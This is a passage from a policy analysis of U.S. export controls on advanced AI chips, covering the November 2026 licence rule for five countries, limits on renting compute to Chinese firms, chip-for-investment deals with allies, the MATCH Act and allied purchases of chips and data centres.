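Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also covers re-exports and transfers within those countries. Thailand is a treaty ally, and Brazil is too if the Rio Treaty counts.

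The licence requirement does not apply to chips going to a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. Allied companies have no such exemption. If a Japanese cloud company and an American one build identical data centres in Malaysia, only the Japanese company has to wait for a licence, which puts it at a disadvantage.

The commerce secretary may add any country to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. Poland and Portugal can buy freely under this rule, but Washington could change that without writing a new rule.

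The November rule also affects chip designers. Factories that make advanced chips for other companies must presume that a chip is a restricted AI chip unless certain evidence shows otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to provide that evidence when the designer is in a country that needs a licence. A designer in Singapore may therefore find it harder to have advanced chips made in Taiwan, even if they are not restricted AI chips.

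#### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The chips stayed in Malaysia or Japan, and only the results of the calculations went to China.

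The new control requires a licence if an exporter knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world, so German and Japanese operators have to comply. BIS considers each application individually.

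"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. That many B200s would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip server racks. Suppose a data centre in Frankfurt rents 300 B200s to a Chinese software company. At 36,000 TPP each, the chips total 10.8 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the company rents another 100 in Dublin and the two sites work as one system, the total rises to 14.4 million and the control applies.

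Morrison Foerster explains that the control also covers changes of use. An operator that bought chips to serve German customers and later rents them to a Chinese customer needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators must also check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

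The rules include an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. Compliance may be hard to check from outside, because the same chips can be switched to training language models.

### Nvidia halts shipments

The rule stopped deliveries within a week. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro, which build such servers, told buyers there that Nvidia was blocking their orders. The report did not mention Brazil.

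The limit here was clearly legal, since the orders existed and the servers were apparently ready to ship. But the rule does not ban these sales, and it includes a conditional 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way. Nvidia seems to have gone further than the law required while it worked out how to comply. Three people familiar with the matter did not know whether the halt would be temporary, and it is unclear whether it covered American-owned data centres, which are exempt from the rule.

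Nvidia had reason to be careful. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive days before the rule appeared, over reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom the United States suspects of spying. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, three days before the news of the halt.

If the halt lasts, Nvidia can send the chips to other customers, some of whom may be in Europe or Japan. A legal limit in one allied or partner country can therefore slightly ease the production shortage in another.

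### How the affected governments responded

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore's government could help American officials check how companies in the country use their chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but Wong promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that use Singapore to get around them. On 17 November the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements that would give users in Singapore continued access to American technology.

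Malaysia had more to lose, because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. The government planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had formally explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). It also wanted to know how the rule would treat data centres that serve third parties, which matters because Malaysian operators rent out much of what they build. Customs officers would help investigate past shipments, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

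In December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies be exported only to the United States, but would reject similar conditions for Chinese and other foreign companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The summary of the November rule, which covers chips going into Malaysia, contains no such condition. Anwar was talking about exports from Malaysia, so his remarks probably refer to wider trade talks that were still going on.

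On 6 December Anwar told two ministers to ask chipmakers how the restrictions would affect them, and warned that the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers. He also hoped the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) would take a common position, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). Four of the five listed countries belong to ASEAN, but their interests differ. Singapore mainly handles sales of chips that go elsewhere, while Malaysia has large buildings to fill with chips.

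In Brazil, the licence requirement could affect both the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centres it has encouraged with a special investment programme, according to Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complains that BIS never explained why Brazil was on the list. The newsletter suspects that the whole country was listed because of one data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok, founded by the Chinese company ByteDance, is due to be the main user.

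### How strong is the evidence of diversion?

Chinese companies have obtained restricted computing power mainly by using chips smuggled into China and by renting chips in other countries, which was usually legal. Grunewald estimates that these two sources make up almost half of China's AI compute, which suggests a large gap in the controls. But the estimate does not show how much of that compute comes through any one of the five countries.

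#### Smuggling

The most specific public figures come from Juniewicz's comparison of customs records, in which China reported importing about $3 billion more in servers from Malaysia than Malaysia reported exporting to China. Smuggling would produce this gap, because a seller in Malaysia who is breaking American rules has a reason to hide the destination, while the buyer in China has little reason to hide the delivery from Chinese customs.

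Some of the gap may have innocent explanations. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next, so servers assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear in only one set of figures. Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may also be missing from the exporter's records, and the "servers" category includes many machines without restricted AI chips. The $3 billion gap is therefore evidence that something is wrong with the recorded trade, but it is not a reliable estimate of chip smuggling.

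If all of it consisted of AI servers, it would amount to roughly 75,000 chips over two years, at about $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought 140,000 chips into China through all routes in 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. These estimates are enough to establish that smuggling is a serious problem, but they are too rough to rank countries by risk.

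Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used only 1% of its chips, according to Tham. Wong says companies pay for the chips in Singapore and have most of them shipped straight to other countries. The gap shows where Nvidia sends its invoices and is little evidence of where the chips end up. Some may still have gone to China, but proving that would take shipping records for the other 21%.

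Individual investigations can provide better evidence, but the best-known one has been inconclusive. Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, and BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed that June. A former executive received a stern warning for giving police inaccurate information and may not return to Singapore. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) says investigations involving Megaspeed and Supermicro were still under way in November 2026.

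#### Remote access

The evidence on renting is stronger, partly because the companies involved had less to hide. The resale of thousands of B300 chips after the November rule suggests that Chinese demand was real and had relied on data centres outside China.

Calling this evasion is harder to justify, because a Malaysian company that rented chips to a Chinese customer in 2025 could point to BIS's published position that no export had taken place. Morrison Foerster describes some of the new rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements as "contestable". Washington had good reason to close the gap if it wanted to limit China's computing power, but it had known about the gap for years and chosen to leave it open.

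### Do allies and partners pay for other people's evasion?

U.S. export rules place little burden on most treaty allies. A German or Polish company can still buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it, and has to apply for a licence only if it rents a large number to Chinese customers. The burden is heavier in the five listed countries, where a hospital or bank with no Chinese connections needs the same licence as a suspected smuggler.

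BIS can answer that it cannot reliably tell honest buyers from smugglers in advance. The control on renting depends on what the exporter knows, and a smuggler will lie about the customer. A licence lets officials check the buyer before the chips leave. This is a good argument for requiring licences for Malaysia, where customs records suggest a problem. It is weaker for Singapore, which uses few chips and has already let American inspectors in, and weakest for Brazil, where no comparable evidence of smuggling is public.

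The exemption for American companies is hard to justify on anti-smuggling grounds alone. American courts and regulators can reach an American parent company more easily, but they can also cooperate with courts in Japan or Britain, whose companies get no exemption. Supermicro, one of the companies in the current investigations, is also American. The exemption makes more sense as a way to keep American cloud companies' projects in the region running while Washington tightens control over everyone else.

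U.S. policy towards China makes the complaint more persuasive. The Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing H200 sales to China case by case in January 2026, so by the end of the year a Thai university and an approved Chinese company both needed a U.S. licence to buy the chip.

How much the five countries lose will depend on how quickly BIS handles applications. An honest buyer who gets a licence in three weeks has only some extra paperwork, but if the licence takes nine months, the buyer may have an empty data centre and loan payments to make, and Nvidia may have sold the chips to someone else.

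## What do Washington and its allies trade for access to chips?

Washington has offered access to AI chips in return for investment, purchases and tighter controls on China, and its partners have mostly responded with promises. Governments can enforce the tariffs and export licences in these deals, but the largest sums are only statements of intent, including the EU's plan to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and the Gulf states' investment pledges of around a trillion dollars each. None of the published terms requires Nvidia to deliver chips by a set date.

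### What each side could withhold

The United States controls the leading chip designs and the permission to export them. Its allies and partners supply most of the machines, materials, memory and factories used to make the chips.

The shortage makes it easier for Washington to carry out a threat to withhold chips from one small country. If it refused a licence for 10,000 chips bound for Denmark, Nvidia could sell them to another waiting customer, whereas in a glut it would lose the sale. The harm to the United States would come later, because Denmark would have a reason to support competing chips and its neighbours would wonder whether they were next. Carrying out a threat against all allies at once would also hurt American cloud companies, which run data centres in those countries.

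The suppliers have stronger threats, but carrying them out would do the suppliers themselves serious harm. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from serving the factories that make Nvidia's chips, ASML would lose its best customers, and European buyers would run short of chips along with everyone else. If South Korea withheld memory, its two memory makers would lose some of their most valuable orders, while Micron, their American competitor, could sell everything it made at a higher price. Taiwan could do the most damage, but it depends on American weapons and diplomatic support.

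An earlier dispute between two U.S. allies suggests how such a threat can fail. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers kept producing, and South Korea paid to develop its own suppliers and bought from other countries. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, its companies' customers had a good reason to look for other suppliers.

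Suppliers therefore have more practical leverage when Washington wants something new from them. The Dutch government can preserve ASML's revenue by declining to tighten its controls on China, but it would destroy that revenue by cutting off TSMC.

Hosting data centres may offer another kind of leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare it with membership of the oil cartel OPEC, and suggest that a country with even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real harm if it could credibly switch it off. But American companies own many of the chips in allied countries, while oil producers own their oil. A government that shut the chips down would also cut off its own businesses.

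### What the main bargains contain

The table gives the terms as governments first announced them, or later raised them in Saudi Arabia's case.

| Arrangement | Partner's side | American side | What is enforceable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU framework, August 2025 | $40 billion of AI chip purchases and tighter security rules | 15% cap on tariffs on EU semiconductors | Tariffs, once each side puts them into law |
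| UAE, from May 2025 | $1.4 trillion of investment over ten years, including data centres in the United States | Export licences for AI chips | The licences and their conditions |
| Saudi Arabia, from May 2025 | $600 billion of investment, later raised to almost $1 trillion | Export licences for AI chips | The licences and their conditions |
| Taiwan, January 2026 | $250 billion of company investment and $250 billion of credit guarantees | Relief from chip tariffs for companies that build in the United States | Tariff relief |
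| American AI Exports Program, July 2025 | Buys American AI systems | Loans, guarantees and diplomatic help | Individual contracts and loans |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Cooperation on supply chains | Cooperation on supply chains | Nothing in the declaration |

#### The EU's $40 billion

The EU's pledge comes from the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025). The German Marshall Fund (2025), a transatlantic think tank, points out that the framework is not legally binding, and its wording is also cautious. According to The Brussels Times' *EU*, the EU "intends to procure" $750 billion of American energy products by 2028 and at least $40 billion of AI chips for its computing centres, with no target date for the chips.

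Each chip and its share of a server costs about $40,000, so $40 billion would buy about a million chips, twice as many as the EU's five planned gigafactories would use. For Nvidia, though, $40 billion is only about a month's revenue at the rate it reached in late 2026.

The pledge is also hard to verify. The Commission does not normally buy chips for Europe's companies, and it is unclear whether Microsoft's purchases for a data centre in Frankfurt would count. If they did, the EU might meet its target without changing any policy. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope (2026) welcomed the implementation of the wider trade agreement, but nobody appears to have published a count of chips bought towards the $40 billion.

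The security terms may matter more to Washington. Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025) reports that an EU official called adopting and maintaining U.S.-approved security requirements a key part of the deal. The purpose was to prevent leaks to "destinations of concern", which the South China Morning Post takes to mean China. Washington had dropped the Diffusion Rule three months earlier, and the framework gave it another way to influence where chips in Europe end up.

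#### The Gulf deals

The Gulf deals were closer to a direct exchange, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia needed licences and had money to invest. In May 2025 President Trump and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE also agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home. Under preliminary terms reported at the time, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building in the UAE.

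The licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. G42's allowance was about a third of what it would have received in one year under the reported terms. Those chips would draw tens of megawatts, a small part of the planned five gigawatts. American companies could apply for licences separately, and Microsoft had already obtained some for its UAE data centres.

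The investment pledges are much harder to enforce than the licences. Saudi Arabia's pledge of almost $1 trillion is close to its yearly economic output, and such totals usually include purchases and projects that were already planned. Washington could still encourage payment by granting licences in stages and withholding the next one if the money does not arrive. The war with Iran has since made the data centres less certain.

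#### Taiwan and the chip tariffs

Taiwan wanted protection from American tariffs on the chips it sells, and did not need to bargain for permission to buy chips. In January 2026 the two governments agreed that Taiwanese companies building chip factories in the United States could import up to 2.5 times the new factory's capacity free of any national-security tariff during construction, and up to 1.5 times afterwards.

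A company building a factory for 100,000 wafers a year could therefore import the equivalent of 250,000 wafers a year duty-free. Once the factory opened, the allowance would fall to 150,000, but the factory would make another 100,000 in the United States. The company could still supply American customers with the same total, 40% of it made locally.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the $250 billion of promised investment included $100 billion that TSMC had already committed in 2025. American customers were asking for the capacity anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the investment the tariffs caused.

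The chip tariff that took effect in January 2026 was narrower than earlier threats had suggested. It charged 25% on certain advanced chips, including H200s bound for China, but exempted chips for American data centres. Washington had a reason to keep it narrow, since a broad tariff would have raised costs for the American companies that buy most of the world's AI chips. A tariff on chips entering the United States does not directly raise the price of a chip shipped from Taiwan to Germany, but it could raise the price if the German buyer orders from a server maker in Texas.

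#### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, cloud services, AI models, security and applications. The U.S. government selects packages and can support them with loans, loan guarantees and diplomacy. The companies still have to follow the export rules.

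The package could help a country that has electricity but little capital, because a guarantee makes borrowing easier. It does not directly ease a wafer shortage, so a subsidised buyer in one country may simply move ahead of an unsubsidised one in another. It also ties the buyer to American suppliers for more than chips, which makes it less attractive to a government that wants its own cloud companies and models.

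Pax Silica is a diplomatic group that covers the supply chain from critical minerals to AI data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025. Qatar and the UAE were the eighth and ninth to join (Hudson Institute, 2026), and the EU signed in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington.

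Signing has not guaranteed easier access to chips. Singapore was one of the first seven signatories, yet Washington imposed a licence requirement on it eleven months later. The UAE also still needs licences.

The group now also deals with AI regulation, which has little to do with supply. Thirty-five countries have signed a separate statement on AI, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Washington may therefore gain support for its approach to AI regulation without promising any chips in return.

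### The MATCH Act and pressure on toolmakers

The United States also wants the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling certain chipmaking machines to China and to stop maintaining some that are already there. After talks that began in 2018, American officials persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. In 2023 the three countries agreed to restrict more equipment, including some of the older deep ultraviolet machines.

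Their rules still differed. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Dutch and Japanese companies can still service equipment in Chinese factories, even equipment they could no longer sell there. In October 2025 a U.S. House committee found that inconsistent controls had allowed Chinese companies to buy nearly $40 billion of advanced tools legally, according to PYMNTS's *Defense Spending Law Restricts US Investment in Chinese Tech Companies*. Senator Ricketts, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, complains that allied companies fill orders that American toolmakers have to refuse (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

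#### What the bill would do

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. The act would restrict sales and servicing of immersion lithography machines, some etching equipment and other important tools, according to CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026). The restrictions would cover advanced Chinese factories and the leading Chinese chipmakers, but not factories in China that American or allied companies control. That exception matters to South Korea, whose memory makers have large factories in China.

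As introduced, the bill would work in stages:

1. Within 60 days of becoming law, American agencies identify the equipment that China cannot easily replace.
2. Allied governments have 150 days from the same date to show enough progress towards matching the American controls.
3. If they do not, the Commerce Department applies American rules to their companies' products, unless the government uses a national security waiver to allow more time for talks.

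The last stage relies on the foreign direct product rule, which already covers chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware points out that almost every advanced chipmaking tool depends on some American software, measuring equipment or other technology. Washington could therefore claim control over a Dutch machine sold to a Chinese customer even if ASML assembled it entirely outside the United States.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, and the last senator they needed consented on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Negotiators had softened the ban on servicing so that ASML could maintain restricted tools in China with American permission. If Trump signed the defence bill in the last week of December, the 150 days would end in late May 2027.

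#### The Dutch and Japanese responses

In November, the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", arguing that each country should set its own export rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch cabinet has also taken its campaign against the US bill to Brussels (DutchReview, *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*).

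China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the softened bill would allow some servicing and other customers might buy some of the machines. TSMC needs more equipment, and its advanced factories use deep ultraviolet machines as well as the newer extreme ultraviolet ones. Tighter controls on China could therefore ease the chip shortage slightly, but only after the factories had installed the machines and started production.

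Japan has said much less in public. Like the Netherlands, it declined to comment when the bill appeared, although the bill would affect Tokyo Electron and other Japanese toolmakers. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, both governments have taken significant steps against China, often discreetly, while trying to avoid Chinese retaliation. Japan's silence could reflect the same caution, so it doesn't necessarily mean consent.

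Even a willing government may struggle to meet the 150-day deadline. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* stresses that effective controls need enforcement staff and political will as well as legal powers. A law passed in time will still achieve little if customs officers cannot recognise restricted components.

#### Would tighter controls work?

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that restricting sales would push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. He has a commercial interest, but CNAS also accepts that American controls have intensified China's efforts. It counters that China has been trying to build its own chip industry since at least 2015, and that Chinese engineers already learn from imported machines and the people who service them. CNAS expects China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running without foreign servicing.

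Both arguments can be right, because controls could reduce Chinese chip production for several years and still leave China with a stronger tool industry later. The bill makes more sense to people who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive than to those who expect the competition to last decades.

CNAS supports the bill but concedes that allies can fairly complain that Washington wants their companies to give up Chinese revenue while Nvidia may still sell China some advanced chips. The December package would partly address this by banning sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, but Washington had not been licensing those sales. The H200 would remain under case-by-case review. ASML would lose existing business, while Nvidia would mainly lose potential future sales.

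Another bill in the package would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Nvidia has already said that smaller cloud customers outside the United States must install software that can track their processors for American audits. Allied buyers may therefore have to accept inspection to get chips, even where they need no licence.

### Do chips bring allies closer?

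Pax Silica's growth is the most visible sign that chips bring countries closer to the United States. The EU has also agreed to adopt American security requirements, and Singapore has offered to help American officials check how companies use their chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that foreign data centres built with American technology give their hosts a greater stake in America's success.

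However, the governments gave up little by taking these steps, and most had other reasons to take them. The EU was trying to limit tariffs, while Singapore was trying to protect its access to chips and its reputation as a trading centre. A government that gave up substantial Chinese revenue to secure American chips would be stronger evidence. The Dutch restrictions of 2023 come closest, but the Netherlands could already buy chips without a licence, so it probably did not impose the restrictions to secure access.

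Others think these bargains make alliances transactional and encourage countries to hedge. The Gulf deals were openly transactional, and the dispute over ASML has made the Dutch government more hostile to American controls. CNAS reports that allies are confused because the White House seems willing to do business with China while Congress wants to stop it. If the rules look negotiable, a government has good reason to delay a difficult concession in case the next administration no longer wants it.

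There is less evidence that allies have begun to leave the American system. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a joint AI data-centre venture between France and the UAE, worth more than $30 billion, and Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's call for middle powers to work together. But France and the UAE announced their venture in February 2025, before the Gulf and EU deals, and Nvidia later joined it. France may have reduced its dependence on American money and cloud companies, but not on American chips. A large European order for Huawei processors would be much clearer evidence that allies were leaving.

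Chips may also matter less to most allies than tariffs and defence. The EU framework included $40 billion for chips, about 3% of a total that also covered $750 billion of energy purchases and $600 billion of expected investment in the United States. The German Marshall Fund notes that the EU also promised to buy more American military equipment, without giving an amount. In 2025, Japan and South Korea offered $550 billion and $350 billion of investment, mainly to obtain lower tariffs on cars and other exports.

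These sums are a poor guide to importance, because some of the spending would have happened anyway and chips can matter far more than their price suggests. But tariffs and defence still seem to explain the deals with Europe, Japan and South Korea better than chip access does. These allies could already buy chips without a licence, so Washington had little access to offer them. In the Gulf, permission to buy chips was worth a great deal, as the deals there show. The five countries that came under licence rules in November 2026 now also have more reason to negotiate over chips.

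Europe might get better terms if it used ASML as shared leverage. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that the EU bargains from a weaker position because it has no common semiconductor policy, and that the United States treats a divided Europe as easier to manage. But the Netherlands would suffer most of the harm from using ASML in a dispute, while the benefits would be spread across the EU. Poland, which depends heavily on American military support, might not want a confrontation.

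### The proposal for a coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want to replace separate deals with a loose network of democracies that builds and governs AI together. Members would speed up reviews of one another's investments, recognise one another's AI safety tests and cooperate on scarce minerals. The most ambitious suggestion is an export system that gives members preferential access to chips in return for adopting shared security standards. It would resemble the Diffusion Rule, but allies would help write it.

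Part of the argument is practical, since privacy laws require some customers to use data centres in their own country and opposition to new sites is growing in the United States. The Gulf can take some projects but may not have enough electricity for all of them. Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 1,900 in India, 4,300 in the United States and 9,500 in China. The United States and its main allies would together come much closer to China's total, and adding India would put them well ahead.

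A country that runs defence AI on its own soil also keeps more control over the models and the data they process, although it would still depend on foreign chips.

The third argument is political. Phillips-Robins and colleagues believe that authoritarian governments are more likely to use AI for repression and to hide dangerous failures. They want democracies to have a clear lead to reduce the pressure to neglect safety.

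While chips are scarce, any extra chips for one coalition member must come from another buyer. Canada might get chips that would have gone to the UAE, as the proposal intends, but it might also get chips that would have gone to Germany. The electricity figures also overstate the coalition's advantage, because homes and factories already use most of that power, and a German developer waiting for a grid connection cannot use surplus power in Quebec.

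Membership would be another source of conflict. A coalition of democracies would include India, which has no defence treaty with the United States, and exclude Gulf governments that host American forces. Thailand, a treaty ally with a history of military coups, would be hard to classify. Any preferential system would have to choose which countries to favour, and the Diffusion Rule's choices caused protests. Negotiating membership might reduce the resentment, but each existing member would have reason to keep the group small while chips were scarce.

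Allies also have reason to doubt that Washington would keep its side of the agreement, because it changed its chip rules so often in 2025 and 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge the worries about American reliability but consider American technology and capital indispensable. That explains why an ally might join, but a government deciding whether to build its power grid around promised chips would also want to know what happens if a later president cancels them. A treaty or an act of Congress would protect allies better than an executive programme, but would be harder to pass and slower to adapt as the technology changed.

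## Have allied governments secured chips by buying them and building data centres?

Allied governments have secured thousands of AI chips, but far fewer than the hundreds of thousands they have announced. South Korea paid for about 13,000 in 2025 and had roughly 10,000 in use by November 2026. Nvidia has promised the country 260,000, though nobody has published a full count of deliveries. The EU announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025 and was still accepting bids in December 2026. No public evidence shows that any government got chips sooner than a private company with the same money would have.

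### South Korea's state purchases

In February 2025 the South Korean government planned to buy 10,000 AI chips. A supplementary budget in May provided 1.46 trillion won, about $1.1 billion, and the target rose to 13,000. The science ministry placed the chips with Korean cloud companies, which it chose after a month of bidding and site inspections, according to *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

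| Operator | Chips bought | For government projects | For the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 B200s | 6,120 | 1,536 |
| Naver Cloud | 3,056 H200s | 2,296 | 760 |
| Kakao | 2,424 B200s | 2,040 | 384 |
| Total | 13,136 | 10,456 | 2,680 |

The ministry wanted all the chips by the end of 2025, but only some had arrived by 1 December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Initial Batch of Nvidia GPUs Arrives in Korea* (2025). In November 2026 the vice science minister, Ryu Jemyung, said that 10,000 chips bought with that budget had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). Ryu was probably counting only the government's share, which is close to 10,000.

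Universities, research institutes and companies were to apply for time on the chips through a single website. The ministry and the operators judge the proposals and reassign idle chips. Naver's H200s, the older model, are mainly for universities and research institutes. The largest cluster, at NHN Cloud, has 4,080 chips in 510 servers. The state's chips also support a national project to develop Korean AI models.

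The purchase cost about 111 million won, or $84,000, per chip. That is roughly twice the usual $40,000 for a chip and its share of a server, so the budget presumably also covered networking, cooling and some running costs.

The ministry made a second purchase in June 2026, choosing Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group to supply 10,000 newer chips, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin, for about 2 trillion won (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). The cost per chip rose by 80%, to 200 million won. The government may still have got more computing power for its money, because a Rubin chip is much faster than a B200.

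### Nvidia's promise of 260,000 chips

Nvidia made its much larger promise on 31 October 2025, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. The government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai would each get about 50,000 chips, and Naver Cloud would get 60,000. About four-fifths of the chips would go to private companies.

Nvidia (2025) gave no delivery dates in its press release. It said SK Group was "designing" a site that could hold 50,000 chips and that the government's supply would grow "over the next several years". Some of the chips for SK and Naver are RTX PRO 6000s, which use graphics memory instead of scarce HBM but are less suitable for training very large models, so the promise is worth less than 260,000 B200s would be.

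Sina's *英伟达将为韩国供应26万块GPU 与三星电子、SK集团等巨头合作AI* (2026) cites a Yonhap report that valued the 260,000 chips Nvidia promised South Korea at up to 14 trillion won, or about 54 million won each. That is half of what the government paid per chip in its first purchase. If the estimate is right, it probably leaves out much of the cost of installing and running the chips.

It is also unclear whether the first 13,000 chips count towards the promise. Nvidia described them as the start of the government's 50,000, while The Asia Business Daily reported that they were separate.

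By November 2026 the South Korean government had secured computing power equivalent to about 21,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, expected the rest of the government's 50,000 chips by early 2027. The ministry will buy 35,000 of the 50,000 directly and get the other 15,000 through a planned National AI Computing Center.

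Bae's 21,000 is about twice the number that Ryu had described as running a few days earlier. The government's share of the first purchase and the 10,000 chips from the second add up to about 20,500, so "secured" may include chips on order. Bae also counted in B200 equivalents, whereas Nvidia promised a number of chips. If the government measures its progress in B200 equivalents, it could reach 50,000 with fewer than 50,000 chips.

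There is no similar public count for the four companies. The government has clearly confirmed delivery of only the 10,000 chips in use. Even if these count towards the total, they make up about 4% of it.

Jensen Huang's resignation that month briefly cast doubt on the rest. A day later, Nvidia told the ministry that its plans had not changed. Elon Musk then wrote that many of Huang's deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", and an industry official told Nam that verbal commitments might need checking to ensure they led to deliveries. Huang has since returned.

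Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep its promise. Samsung and SK Group's SK Hynix make the HBM that Nvidia needs, and the two groups are due to receive 100,000 of the chips. In November 2026 Nvidia also paid about $1 billion for 4.13% of Naver. An ally without companies like these might not get a similar promise even if it offered to buy as many chips.

### The EU's AI gigafactories

The EU plans up to seven very large AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories. An early request for ideas drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, when the EU expected to support only four or five sites, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. The number of sites later rose, but the planned public funding fell from €20 billion to €10 billion, according to Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* on the Czech site Lupa.cz.

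The tender has two categories, which differ in size and funding. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the tender, gives the sizes in H100 equivalents in a preliminary briefing, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). The amounts below are for each site.

| | Medium (Lot 1) | Large (Lot 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum size at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
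| EU money for the first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The EU would contribute €5 billion if all seven projects go ahead, and member states would have to match it. The organisers hope private investors will add at least €20 billion. So far the EU has committed only the €1 billion for the first phase. The other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

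By these figures, the sites would also be smaller than the phrase "100,000 advanced chips" suggests. About 44,000 B200s equal 100,000 H100s by the performance measure in American export rules. At their minimum full size, the seven sites would together have 600,000 H100 equivalents, or 4% of the 15 million sold worldwide by early 2026. They would still more than double the EU's AI compute, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026).

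#### How the funding works

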